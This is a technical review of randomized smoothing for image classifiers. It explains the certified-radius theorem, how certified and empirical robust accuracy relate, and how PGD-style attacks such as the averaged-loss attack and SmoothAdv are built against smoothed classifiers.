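# Testing randomized smoothing with PGD and with AutoAttack's APGD: does the choice of attack change reported robustness?

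## What randomized smoothing guarantees and how its robustness is reported

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary image classifier into one whose answer provably stays the same under any sufficiently small change to the image. It is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a neural network misclassifies them. Papers on smoothing tend to report two kinds of robustness number. The first is derived from a mathematical guarantee, and the second is measured by attacking the classifier and counting the images it still classifies correctly, so it may depend on the attack. PGD (projected gradient descent) is the usual choice. APGD, a variant that sets its own step size, is part of AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that needs no tuning.

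"Small" here refers to ℓ2 distance, the straight-line distance between two images treated as lists of pixel values. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. The ℓ2 ball of radius r around an image x is the set of all images within distance r of x, and an attacker with budget r may submit any image in that ball. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, a budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

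Most evaluations assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture, weights and defence. For randomized defences, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the particular draws made at test time.

### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

Smoothing starts from a base classifier f, which can be any network that takes an image and returns a class. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image:

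g(x) = argmax_c P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise ε is independent in every pixel and has standard deviation σ, which the designer sets to the same value for every input. In effect, g takes a vote among the predictions for noisy copies of x. The noise is much larger than the perturbations g can withstand, and one way to think about the method is that the large random change masks the small adversarial one.

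Earlier authors had already proved guarantees for this construction, but with smaller radii than necessary. The main result of Cohen and colleagues, their Theorem 1, is the sharp version. Suppose that under the noise f returns some class c_A with probability at least p_A, and returns each other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Then g(x + δ) = c_A for every perturbation δ whose ℓ2 length is less than

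R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

R is the certified radius, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. A standard Gaussian variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5, R is about 0.64 for a 90–10 split between two classes and about 1.16 for a 99–1 split.

The theorem assumes nothing about f beyond these probabilities, so it applies to networks far too large for other methods of proof. The formula is still in use for the same reason. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) builds on the same closed-form certificate and cites this independence from the model as the reason smoothing works with any classifier.

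The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. For a fixed perturbation δ, the noisy copies of x form a cloud centred at x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. g keeps its answer only if f assigns c_A to more than half of the shifted cloud. We know only that f assigns c_A to a share p_A of the original cloud, so the proof must find which of the classifiers that do this assigns c_A to the smallest share of the shifted cloud.

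Such a classifier would assign c_A to the points where the shifted cloud is least dense relative to the original, and the other class to the rest. The ratio of the shifted density to the original at a point z has the form exp(aδᵀz + b) with a = 1/σ², so it depends only on how far z lies along δ and grows in that direction. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about optimal statistical tests, therefore implies that the worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. This classifier returns c_A at x′ exactly when δᵀ(x′ − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A).

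The rest of the proof is one-dimensional. The boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, and the shift moves the centre of the cloud towards it by ‖δ‖. The share of the cloud on the c_A side falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This bound equals R when p_B = 1 − p_A. With more than two classes, the proof adds a second half-space for the runner-up and compares the two shares.

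*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof of the same radius. It shows that Φ⁻¹ of a class's smoothed probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. The top class's value can fall at that rate while the runner-up's rises at the same rate, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit of distance. The two values therefore cannot meet before distance R, and the 2 in this rate explains the factor of one half in the formula.

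Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues shows that the radius R is tight in the sense that, for any δ longer than R, some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B makes g change its answer. That classifier need not be the network being tested. They also construct a base classifier for which g gives the same answer everywhere, even though the certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero. The certificate therefore gives no information about whether g changes its answer beyond R for a particular network.

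The theorem also guarantees very little if f classifies noisy images poorly. A network trained only on clean photographs tends to spread its votes across classes on noisy ones, so p_A stays low and the radius is tiny or absent. Cohen and colleagues therefore train f on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still lists this dependence on noisy training as one of the method's two practical limitations. A newer option is to put a denoiser in front of the classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) use a pretrained diffusion model (a type of image generator) to clean up each noisy copy in a single step before the network classifies it. The denoiser counts as part of f, so the same formula applies.

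### PREDICT and CERTIFY

Nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the theorem as "population-level" because it concerns true probabilities, while an experiment has only samples. Since experiments can't evaluate g exactly, they run one of two sampling procedures, which Cohen and colleagues call PREDICT and CERTIFY.

PREDICT estimates which class g assigns to x. It runs n noisy copies of x through f, counts the votes, and tests whether the counts for the top two classes could plausibly have come from a fair coin. If the p-value is at most α, a small failure probability chosen in advance, PREDICT returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains, returning no class. For example, if 100 votes are split between two classes and α is 0.001, the leading class needs at least 67 votes to be returned. PREDICT is guaranteed, with probability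 at least 1 − α, either to return g(x) or to abstain.

With fewer samples, PREDICT runs faster but abstains more often. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12% of test images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy fell less than abstention rose, from 69% with 10,000 samples to 65% with 100, because g misclassified most of the images on which PREDICT abstained.

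CERTIFY has the harder job of producing a radius, and it works in two stages:

1. It draws a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and takes the most frequent class as its guess for c_A.
2. It draws a fresh and much larger set, usually 100,000, counts how often f returns that class, and computes a lower confidence bound on p_A. The true p_A lies below this bound with probability at most α, usually 0.001.

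CERTIFY needs a fresh draw because the winning class's count in the samples used to select it is, on average, too high. If the lower bound on p_A exceeds one half, CERTIFY sets p_B to one minus that bound and returns the class and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(lower bound on p_A). Otherwise, it abstains. At the usual settings, the chance that it returns a radius within which g is not constant is at most 0.1% per image. Certification is slow. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, it took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. PREDICT with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image.

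Sampling also limits how large the radius can be. Even when all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the lower bound on p_A is only about 0.99993, which gives a radius of roughly 3.8σ. Raising this limit much further takes many more samples.

### Certified accuracy and empirical robust accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images for which g returns the correct class with a certified radius of at least r. Researchers estimate it by running CERTIFY on each test image and counting the cases where the class is correct and R is at least r. This count is approximate because any single certificate may be wrong with probability up to α, but Cohen and colleagues found the difference negligible when α is small. This computation does not involve an attack. More recently, *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), for example, applies the same measure to a newer type of network.

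Certificates need to be compared with the correct labels because a certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays constant, not that it is correct. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in criticizing loose use of the term "guaranteed" robustness. It gives the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which is useless even though every image gets a certificate. Certified accuracy screens out such cases by counting only certificates on correct predictions. This requires known labels, which are available for a test set but not in deployment.

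These are the percentages that Cohen and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, with the radius r at the head of each column:

| Noise level σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

The r = 0 column shows accuracy with no attacker. More noise gives larger certified radii but lowers accuracy on clean images. The value for σ = 0.25 falls to zero at r = 1.0 because sampling caps the certifiable radius at about 0.95 for that noise level. The zero is not evidence that an attacker could fool the classifier at that distance.

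Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after a particular attack with budget r. To measure it for a smoothed classifier, one runs the attack on each test image, passes the altered image to PREDICT and counts the correct answers. Salman and colleagues report both empirical and certified robust accuracy for their smoothed classifiers. The empirical figure tends to be too high, because another attack might have succeeded on an image where this one failed. It also has no meaning without the name and settings of the attack.

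### PGD and the record of broken defences

The attack behind most such figures is PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast the attacker's task as an optimization problem: within the allowed ball B around x, find the point where the classifier's loss L is highest. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier gives the true class y a low probability. PGD starts at x or at a random point of B and repeats the update

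x_{i+1} = Proj_B(x_i + η · g_i).

In the ℓ2 case, g_i is the gradient of L(x_i, y) with respect to the image, rescaled to length one. It points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The step size η stays fixed in the usual version. If a step leaves the ball, Proj_B brings the image back by shrinking the total change from x to length r. The image after a set number of steps is the candidate adversarial example.

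Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima. That looks plausible for the networks they studied, but it did not hold up as a general rule for testing defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute cases in which PGD badly overestimates robustness to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases. The drop was more than 10% for 13 models.

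Others had found the same pattern by designing attacks for individual defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking in which gradients mislead the attack although adversarial examples exist. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, though nearly all had been evaluated against attacks designed for them. When a defence has no certificate, empirical robust accuracy is the only evidence for its robustness, and a stronger attack can invalidate that evidence.

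Athalye and colleagues left defences with provable claims out of their study, so their result does not automatically apply to randomized smoothing. Smoothing is still open to suspicion because it injects a lot of noise. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) observe that defences that inject random noise into a network often owe most of their apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients. But smoothing also has a theorem behind it, so these findings leave open whether a stronger attack would lower its reported robustness too.

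## Which reported numbers an attack can change, and by how much

A stronger attack cannot change certified accuracy, which is computed without an attack. It can lower empirical robust accuracy, but not below the share of images on which the smoothed classifier is robust, and that share is at least the certified accuracy. The choice between PGD and APGD can therefore change empirical robust accuracy by at most the gap between clean and certified accuracy, both of which most smoothing papers already report.

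### The ordering of the four accuracies

Suppose for now that we could evaluate g exactly, as if with unlimited votes. For a given radius r, the true robust accuracy is the share of test images for which g returns the correct class at every point of the ℓ2 ball around the image. Nobody can compute this for a large network, but the certificate bounds it from below and an attack bounds it from above. On the same test images,

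certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

The ordering holds for each image separately, so it also holds for the averages. If g is correct at x and the certified radius is larger than r, then by Theorem 1 g is correct everywhere in the ball. If g is correct everywhere in the ball, it is also correct at the point an attack finds, since the attack must stay in the ball. The last inequality requires counting an image as robust only if g also classifies the unaltered version correctly. Otherwise, a misclassified image could count as robust because the attack accidentally made g classify it correctly. This should be rare, because attacks are designed to cause misclassification.

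An attack affects empirical robust accuracy only through the points it finds. A stronger attack finds errors on more images, which lowers empirical robust accuracy towards true robust accuracy. Agreement between two attacks is harder to interpret, because they may both have found nearly all the errors or may both be missing errors on the same images.

The test images fall into three groups: those that g classifies correctly with a sufficient certificate, those that it misclassifies before any attack, and the undecided images, which it classifies correctly but without a sufficient certificate. The choice of attack can affect the score only on undecided images, so the scores under two attacks can differ by at most clean accuracy minus certified accuracy.

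### How much room the ImageNet results leave

The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues give the following percentages, using at each radius the noise level with the highest certified accuracy:

| Radius r | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49 | 67 | 18 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37 | 57 | 20 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19 | 44 | 25 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12 | 44 | 32 |

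At radius 0.5, this classifier's empirical robust accuracy could be anywhere from 49% to 67%, depending on the attack. If PGD gave 60%, APGD could lower that by at most 11 points.

The row for radius 2.0 differs from the summary table at the start of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, which pairs the 19% with σ = 0.50 and a clean accuracy of 57%, a gap of 38 points. That pairing appears to be a slip. The paper's detailed results show 0% at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.50 and 19% for σ = 1.00, where clean accuracy is 44%. The sampling limit of about 3.8σ is only 1.9 for σ = 0.50, too low to certify any image at radius 2.0. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) also pairs the 19% with 44%. *DiffSmooth* (2023) certified noise-trained ImageNet models of the same kind, and the model with σ = 1.00 reached 18.4% at radius 2.0 and 43.6% at radius 0, again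 a gap of about 25 points.

For any one classifier, the gap between clean and certified accuracy never shrinks as the radius r increases, because clean accuracy does not depend on r and an image certified at one radius is also certified at every smaller one. With σ = 1.00, the gap on ImageNet is 6 points at radius 0.5, 11 at 1.0, 18 at 1.5, 25 at 2.0 and 32 at 3.0. Across classifiers the gap only tends to grow, because a higher σ also lowers clean accuracy. The denoising defence of Carlini and colleagues, for example, has a gap of 12 points at radius 0.5 and 39 at 1.5, but only 31 at 2.0, where they report a version with a higher σ and lower clean accuracy.

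The attacks may still agree when the bracket is wide. True robust accuracy also falls as r grows, and at a large enough radius even a crude attack may find most of the errors. The bracket's width can also be an artefact of the sampling limit, as it is at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.50, where the bracket runs from 0% to 57%.

Training also affects how much the choice of attack can change the reported accuracy. Salman and colleagues trained their base classifiers on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, which raised certified accuracy and usually lowered clean accuracy somewhat. According to the comparison in Carlini and colleagues, the Salman ImageNet classifiers have 56% certified and 65% clean accuracy at radius 0.5, and 27% and 40% at radius 2.0. The gaps between certified and clean accuracy are therefore 9 and 13 points, about half those for the classifiers of Cohen and colleagues,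 which leaves less room for results to differ between attacks.

All these figures carry sampling error. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, so the 18 points at radius 0.5 have a 95% margin of about 3.4 points either way, and the difference between 18 and 20 points in the table means little. This error concerns how well the 500 images represent ImageNet. The ordering still holds on those images, and two attacks on the same 500 can differ on at most 90 of them. On CIFAR-10, where Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 test images, the margin is at most one point.

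The upper end of the bracket also depends on what a paper means by clean accuracy. The 67% above comes from CERTIFY, which needs to show that the correct class wins more than half of the votes, while g needs only more votes for that class than for any other. This may be why PREDICT, with 10,000 votes, scored slightly higher at 69%. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), going from one vote to five on ImageNet raised certified accuracy at radius 0 but lowered clean accuracy. The upper end should be the clean accuracy of whichever procedure scores the attacked images.

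### Why the true radius can exceed R

How much an attack can change the reported accuracy depends on how far beyond the certified radius R the smoothed classifier g stays correct. The certificate has to hold even for the worst-case base classifier, in which all the votes for other classes lie beyond a single flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation δ.

If f is a linear classifier with two classes, R is exactly the distance from x to the boundary, as Cohen and colleagues show, so an attack with a budget slightly larger than R can always succeed. They also give an example at the other extreme, in which g never changes its answer. In a numerical version of that example, the input is a single number x, σ = 1, and f returns class B when its input lies between −0.61 and 0.61 and class A otherwise. At x = 0, class A gets 54% of the votes, so R is only 0.1. But class B's region is centred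 on 0, so moving x in either direction moves the noisy copies away from that region and raises class A's share, which reaches about 70% at x = 1. No attack of any size can therefore make g return B.

An image classifier presumably falls between these extremes. Its mistakes on noisy copies probably lie in many directions around the image, so a step towards some of them moves away from others. An attack that searches just beyond R may therefore find no adversarial example even if it is working properly.

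*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the gap between certified and empirical accuracy to another feature of the worst case: the worst-case classifier switches abruptly between classes at its boundary, whereas a trained network's class probabilities change gradually. The paper measures this with the local Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the network's output per unit of distance near the image. For one CIFAR-10 architecture, the estimated constant fell from 235 without noise in training to 3.8 with σ = 1.0. Knowing an upper limit on this constant gives a larger provable radius for a smoothed classifier that averages such probabilities, especially when the top class has a modest share. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.12, adjusting certified accuracy for the estimated constant brought it closer to the accuracy measured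 under PGD. This helps explain the gap but does not provide a new guarantee, because the constant was estimated by searching for steep places, not by proving a limit.

CERTIFY also underestimates the radius because it uses a lower confidence bound on p_A and treats all the remaining votes as if they went to one other class. Suppose the top class has 60% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%. The full formula gives R = 0.77σ, but CERTIFY would return at most 0.25σ. Cohen and colleagues found that such cases are unusual, since most of the remaining votes tend to go to one class. Delattre and colleagues reduce the underestimate by grouping the less likely classes together, though they note that better confidence intervals do not explain the whole gap.

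### Certification errors and finite votes

The ordering is proved for g, but experiments use CERTIFY and PREDICT, and either procedure can produce results that violate the ordering even though the theorem is correct.

With α = 0.001, CERTIFY returns too large a radius for, on average, at most 0.5 images in 500, or ten in 10,000. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that turns the measured certified accuracy into a lower bound on the share of test images on which g is truly robust. For a measured accuracy of 49% on 500 images, the bound is about 48%, with 99.9% confidence. An attack that breaks one certificate in a large test set may have found one of these overestimated radii, but dozens of broken certificates suggest a bug in the code.

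Finite votes can cause much larger violations. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) point out in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* that the certificate describes the theoretical classifier, while an attacker faces one that takes a limited number of votes. They tested smoothing as a practical defence against black-box attacks, which use only the classifier's answers. The settings that gave high certified robustness were very different from those that stopped the attacks and preserved accuracy.

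PREDICT's abstentions show how this can push measured accuracy below certified accuracy. Take an image to which f assigns the correct class on 90% of noisy copies, with σ = 0.25. Its certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32, so the image counts towards certified accuracy at radius 0.25. Now suppose an attacker finds a perturbation of length 0.25. In the worst case, the correct class's share falls to

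Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.90) − 0.25/0.25) = Φ(0.28) ≈ 0.61.

This is still a majority, so g is still correct, as the certificate guarantees. But with 100 votes and α = 0.001, PREDICT needs about 67 votes for one class to return an answer, and the correct class gets about 61 on average, so PREDICT abstains about 87% of the time. With 10,000 votes, it needs only about 5,165 and the correct class gets about 6,100 on average, so it almost always returns the correct class.

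The same formula gives the distance within which PREDICT returns the correct class at least 99% of the time, whatever the attack does. For this image, assuming that only two classes receive votes, the figures are roughly as follows:

| Votes | Votes needed for an answer | Chance of an answer at a 61% share | Distance with at least 99% correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 67 | 13% | 0.14 |
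| 1,000 | 553 | over 99.9% | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 5,165 | almost 100% | 0.30 |

With 100 votes, the classifier is protected against abstention over less than half of the certified radius of 0.32. More votes extend this protection toward the certified radius but never all the way, because just inside that radius the top class's worst-case share is barely above one half. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can force frequent abstentions there, and suggest that a variant of their theorem could certify a margin between the top two classes instead of only that the top class leads.

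If an evaluator counts abstentions as errors, empirical robust accuracy can fall below certified accuracy even when every certificate is correct. This is a reasonable way to count, since a classifier that abstains is not much use. But the result depends on the number of votes PREDICT uses, and changing that number could affect the result more than changing the attack would. An attack refutes a certificate only if it makes g itself return another class within R. PREDICT returns a class other than g's with probability at most α, so a wrong answer from PREDICT is evidence against the certificate, but an abstention is not.

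Dropping the abstention rule does not remove the problem. Carlini and colleagues mention ten votes as an example of the small number used for prediction. If the correct class has a 61% share and there is one rival, the rival wins a plain majority of ten votes about 15% of the time, and the vote is tied about 19% of the time. A win for the rival would be a wrong answer rather than an abstention, at a point where g is correct.

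### Numbers that do not describe the same thing

The ordering also holds only if both numbers use the same distance, images and classifier. Some published comparisons do not meet these conditions.

Many attacks use the ℓ∞ distance, which limits the change to each pixel value separately instead of the total change. A common ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255 allows all 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image to change at once, giving an ℓ2 distance of up to (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 does not cover such an attack, so empirical accuracy could fall below certified accuracy without contradicting it. The certificate does guarantee protection against changes of about 2.3 levels in every pixel value. The scale of the pixels also affects ℓ2 radii. The diffusion model of Carlini and colleagues takes inputs from −1 to 1, so they halve the radius it gives to compare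 it with results for pixels from 0 to 1. Forgetting this step would double every certified radius.

Comparing figures with different denominators can make the empirical one look better than it is. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certified accuracy, as a share of all test inputs, with robustness under attack, as a share of the inputs classified correctly without an attack. The empirical figure was higher in every case, by up to 30 points, and the paper takes the size of the gap as a sign that its certificates, based on 200 samples, are conservative. The different denominators alone could produce much of such a gap, though the certificates may well be conservative. In the ImageNet example at radius 0.5, suppose an attack succeeded on every undecided image. Empirical robust accuracy would equal the certified 49%, but the share among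 correctly classified images would be 49/67, or 73%. The attack was also a weak test, since it ran PGD on a different model and transferred the results to the smoothed classifier.

Finally, the accuracy under attack and the certified accuracy may belong to different classifiers. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier g. If an evaluator attacks the base classifier f and scores the result with f, accuracy can be far below or far above the certified accuracy of g. In *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021) start from networks trained to resist attacks without smoothing, and convert them into smoothed classifiers only for certification. They say the method preserves empirical robustness, but they mean that of the original network. One of their networks classified only 14% of CIFAR-10 images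 correctly after plain smoothing with σ = 0.5, before any adaptation to noise. An attack result for the original network therefore neither confirms nor limits the certified accuracy of the smoothed one. Nandy and colleagues also choose σ separately for each image. Theorem 1 assumes the same σ at x and at x + δ, so a defence that might choose a different σ for the altered image needs a further argument.

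An evaluator can, however, use f to search for an adversarial example and g to score it. The example still lies in the ball, so the resulting accuracy is a valid upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The bound is probably loose, because a change that fools f on a clean image may not change g's majority vote over noisy copies. Delattre and colleagues say their PGD figures are probably slightly too high because they did not attack the smoothed classifier directly. The attack may therefore account for some of the gap they set out to explain.

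## Building a PGD attack on a smoothed classifier

PGD cannot attack the smoothed classifier g directly, because g has no useful gradient. g counts the labels that the base network gives to noisy copies of the image, and a tiny change to the image usually changes none of those labels. For a fixed set of noise draws, the counts are therefore constant almost everywhere. Attackers instead use the probabilities that the base network computes before it picks a label. The probability of the true class y, written F_y(x), changes gradually with the image, so an attacker can compute gradients on many noisy copies and combine them. This averaging over noise is called expectation over transformation (EOT). The strength of the attack depends on which quantity the attacker averages and over how many noise draws.

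### The attack of Cohen and colleagues

Cohen and colleagues took their attack from *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018), which addressed a different problem, how to break networks trained on adversarial examples. Li, Wang and colleagues argued that such training flattens the loss around each image, so the gradient there is close to zero and gives PGD little guidance. Where the gradient is near zero, the loss rises fastest in the direction where it curves upwards most. Finding that direction exactly is too slow for images, so they approximated it with the gradient at a randomly displaced copy of the image, averaged over many Gaussian displacements to reduce noise.

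This average equals the gradient of the expected loss under Gaussian noise. Li and colleagues point out that it therefore gives the same attack as EOT against a defence that adds Gaussian noise to its inputs. So an attack designed for networks without randomness can also be used against randomized smoothing.

In the version of Cohen and colleagues, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ of length at most r that maximizes

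E[loss(F(x + δ + ε), y)], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The loss is cross-entropy, −log F_y. At each step, the attack draws k fresh noise vectors, adds up the gradients of the loss on the k noisy copies, and takes an ordinary ℓ2 PGD step in the direction of the sum. The attack used a step size η of 0.1, 20 steps and k = 1,000, for a total of 20,000 gradient computations per image. Twenty steps of 0.1 can cover a distance of at most 2.0.

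The purpose of the attack was to check how close the certified radius comes to the true one. Cohen and colleagues took an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, ran CERTIFY with α = 0.01, and attacked the images that it classified correctly and certified. With a budget of 1.5R, where R is the image's own certified radius, the attack succeeded on 17% of these images. With a budget of 2R it succeeded on 53%. (At this σ the sampling limit keeps R just below 1, so 20 steps are enough to reach 2R.)

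These figures show that g is not robust at 1.5R on at least 17% of the certified images. The attack's failure on the other 83% could mean that g is robust well beyond its certificate on most images, or that the attack missed many adversarial examples, and we cannot tell which from this experiment. The figures also do not give an empirical robust accuracy, because every image had a different budget and the test left out images without a certificate.

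People sometimes cite this experiment as a recommendation to evaluate smoothing with PGD. The paper makes no such recommendation. After describing the attack, Cohen and colleagues write that its objective is "not actually the attack objective of interest". The attack succeeds only if some wrong class c_B gets at least as many votes as the true class:

P(f(x + δ + ε) = c_B) ≥ P(f(x + δ + ε) = y).

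Raising the average loss does not necessarily achieve this. They then say that effective attacks on randomized smoothing are outside the scope of their paper. So the appendix records what they ran for one check of tightness and is a poor guide for choosing an attack.

### Averaging the loss or averaging the prediction

Salman and colleagues proposed a different objective, which swaps the order of two operations. The attack of Cohen and colleagues computes the loss on each noisy copy and then averages the losses. SmoothAdv averages the probabilities first and then computes the loss of that average:

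Averaged loss: E[−log F_y(x + δ + ε)]

SmoothAdv: −log E[F_y(x + δ + ε)]

The expectation in SmoothAdv is the output of a soft version of g, in which each noisy copy contributes a probability instead of a whole vote. Maximizing SmoothAdv lowers this output, so it attacks the smoothed classifier itself. By contrast, Salman and colleagues describe maximizing the averaged loss as a search for an adversarial example for the base network that still works after Gaussian noise is added.

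The two objectives are related by Jensen's inequality. Because −log is convex,

−log E[F_y] ≤ E[−log F_y],

with equality only if every noisy copy gives the true class the same probability. The averaged loss is thus an upper bound on the SmoothAdv loss. That is useful to a defender, who wants the loss to be small: pushing down an upper bound eventually pushes down whatever lies beneath it, and training on noisy images does exactly this. An attacker wants the loss to be large, and raising an upper bound guarantees nothing. A few noisy copies with probabilities close to zero can make the averaged loss enormous while the average probability hardly moves.

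A small example shows how much the objectives can differ. Suppose there are only two noise draws, and the attacker must choose between two perturbations. With the first, the true class has probability 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.001 on the other, and with the second, it has probability 0.4 on both.

| Probabilities of the true class | Averaged loss | SmoothAdv | Votes for the true class, if there are two classes |
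| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.001 | 3.51 | 0.80 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 of 2 |

An attacker who maximizes the averaged loss would choose the perturbation that gives 0.9 and 0.001, because its loss of 3.51 is much higher. Nearly all of that loss comes from the copy at 0.001, which the network misclassifies with great confidence. But a confident wrong vote counts no more than a narrow one, so the true class still ties the vote. With 0.4 on both copies, the true class loses both votes. SmoothAdv is higher for this perturbation, so an attacker who maximizes it would choose correctly.

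The gradients show why the averaged loss leads the attack astray. Write p_i for the true class's probability on the i-th of m noisy copies. The gradients with respect to the image are

Averaged loss: −(1/m) Σ (∇p_i / p_i)

SmoothAdv: −(Σ ∇p_i) / (Σ p_i)

The averaged loss divides each copy's gradient by that copy's own probability, whereas SmoothAdv divides every gradient by the same number. The averaged loss therefore multiplies the gradient of a copy with probability 0.001 by 1,000, but multiplies the gradient of a copy with probability 0.9 by only about 1.1.

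Part of this difference cancels, because ∇p_i is itself tiny when the network is very sure either way. The case of two classes can be worked out exactly. Let z_i be the margin, meaning the network's score for the true class minus its score for the other class. Then p_i = 1/(1 + e^(−z_i)), and ∇p_i = p_i(1 − p_i)∇z_i. The averaged loss therefore gives the margin gradient ∇z_i a weight of 1 − p_i. SmoothAdv gives it a weight of p_i(1 − p_i), apart from a factor that is the same for all copies:

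| Probability of the true class on a noisy copy | Weight in the averaged loss | Weight in SmoothAdv |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Both objectives put little weight on copies that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. The averaged loss puts more weight on a copy the more badly it is misclassified, even though the copy already votes for a wrong class. SmoothAdv puts the most weight on copies whose correct-class probability is one half, where a small change can flip the vote.

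The imbalance can be severe at the start of an attack on an image that g classifies well. Suppose that 127 of 128 noisy copies give the true class a probability of 0.999 and the remaining copy gives it 0.01. That misclassified copy gets 89% of the total weight in the averaged loss, compared with 7% in SmoothAdv. The first step on the averaged loss would therefore mostly lower the true-class probability on a copy that is already misclassified.

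The averaged loss can still give a useful attack direction. If the base classifier is linear, ∇z_i is the same for every copy, so the weights don't matter and both objectives give the same direction. A direction that raises the loss on one misclassified copy may well raise it on the others too. How much the averaged loss weakens the attack depends on how much the network's gradient varies across the noisy copies, which has to be measured.

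The published evidence on that point is limited. Salman and colleagues call the distinction crucial in practice, citing Cohen and colleagues as having found attacks on the averaged loss ineffective. Cohen and colleagues reported success rates of 17% and 53% and said that the objective was the wrong one, which is not quite the same as finding the attacks ineffective. Salman and colleagues did not run both objectives on the same classifiers. Their improved certified accuracy on ImageNet is no evidence for the corrected objective either, because they trained those classifiers with a single noise draw per attack, which makes the two objectives the same function, −log p_1. The case for SmoothAdv rests mainly on the mathematics, which is fairly convincing on its own.

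The SmoothAdv objective only approximates the vote. Suppose there are two classes and three noise draws. One perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.4 on every noisy copy, so the true class loses all three votes and the attack succeeds. Another gives it 0.55, 0.55 and 0.01, so the true class wins two of the three votes and the attack fails. The average probability is 0.40 for the first perturbation and 0.37 for the second, so the SmoothAdv objective is higher for the one that fails. With more than two classes, a copy that gives the true class 0.4 may also still vote for it, if no other class gets more than 0.4.

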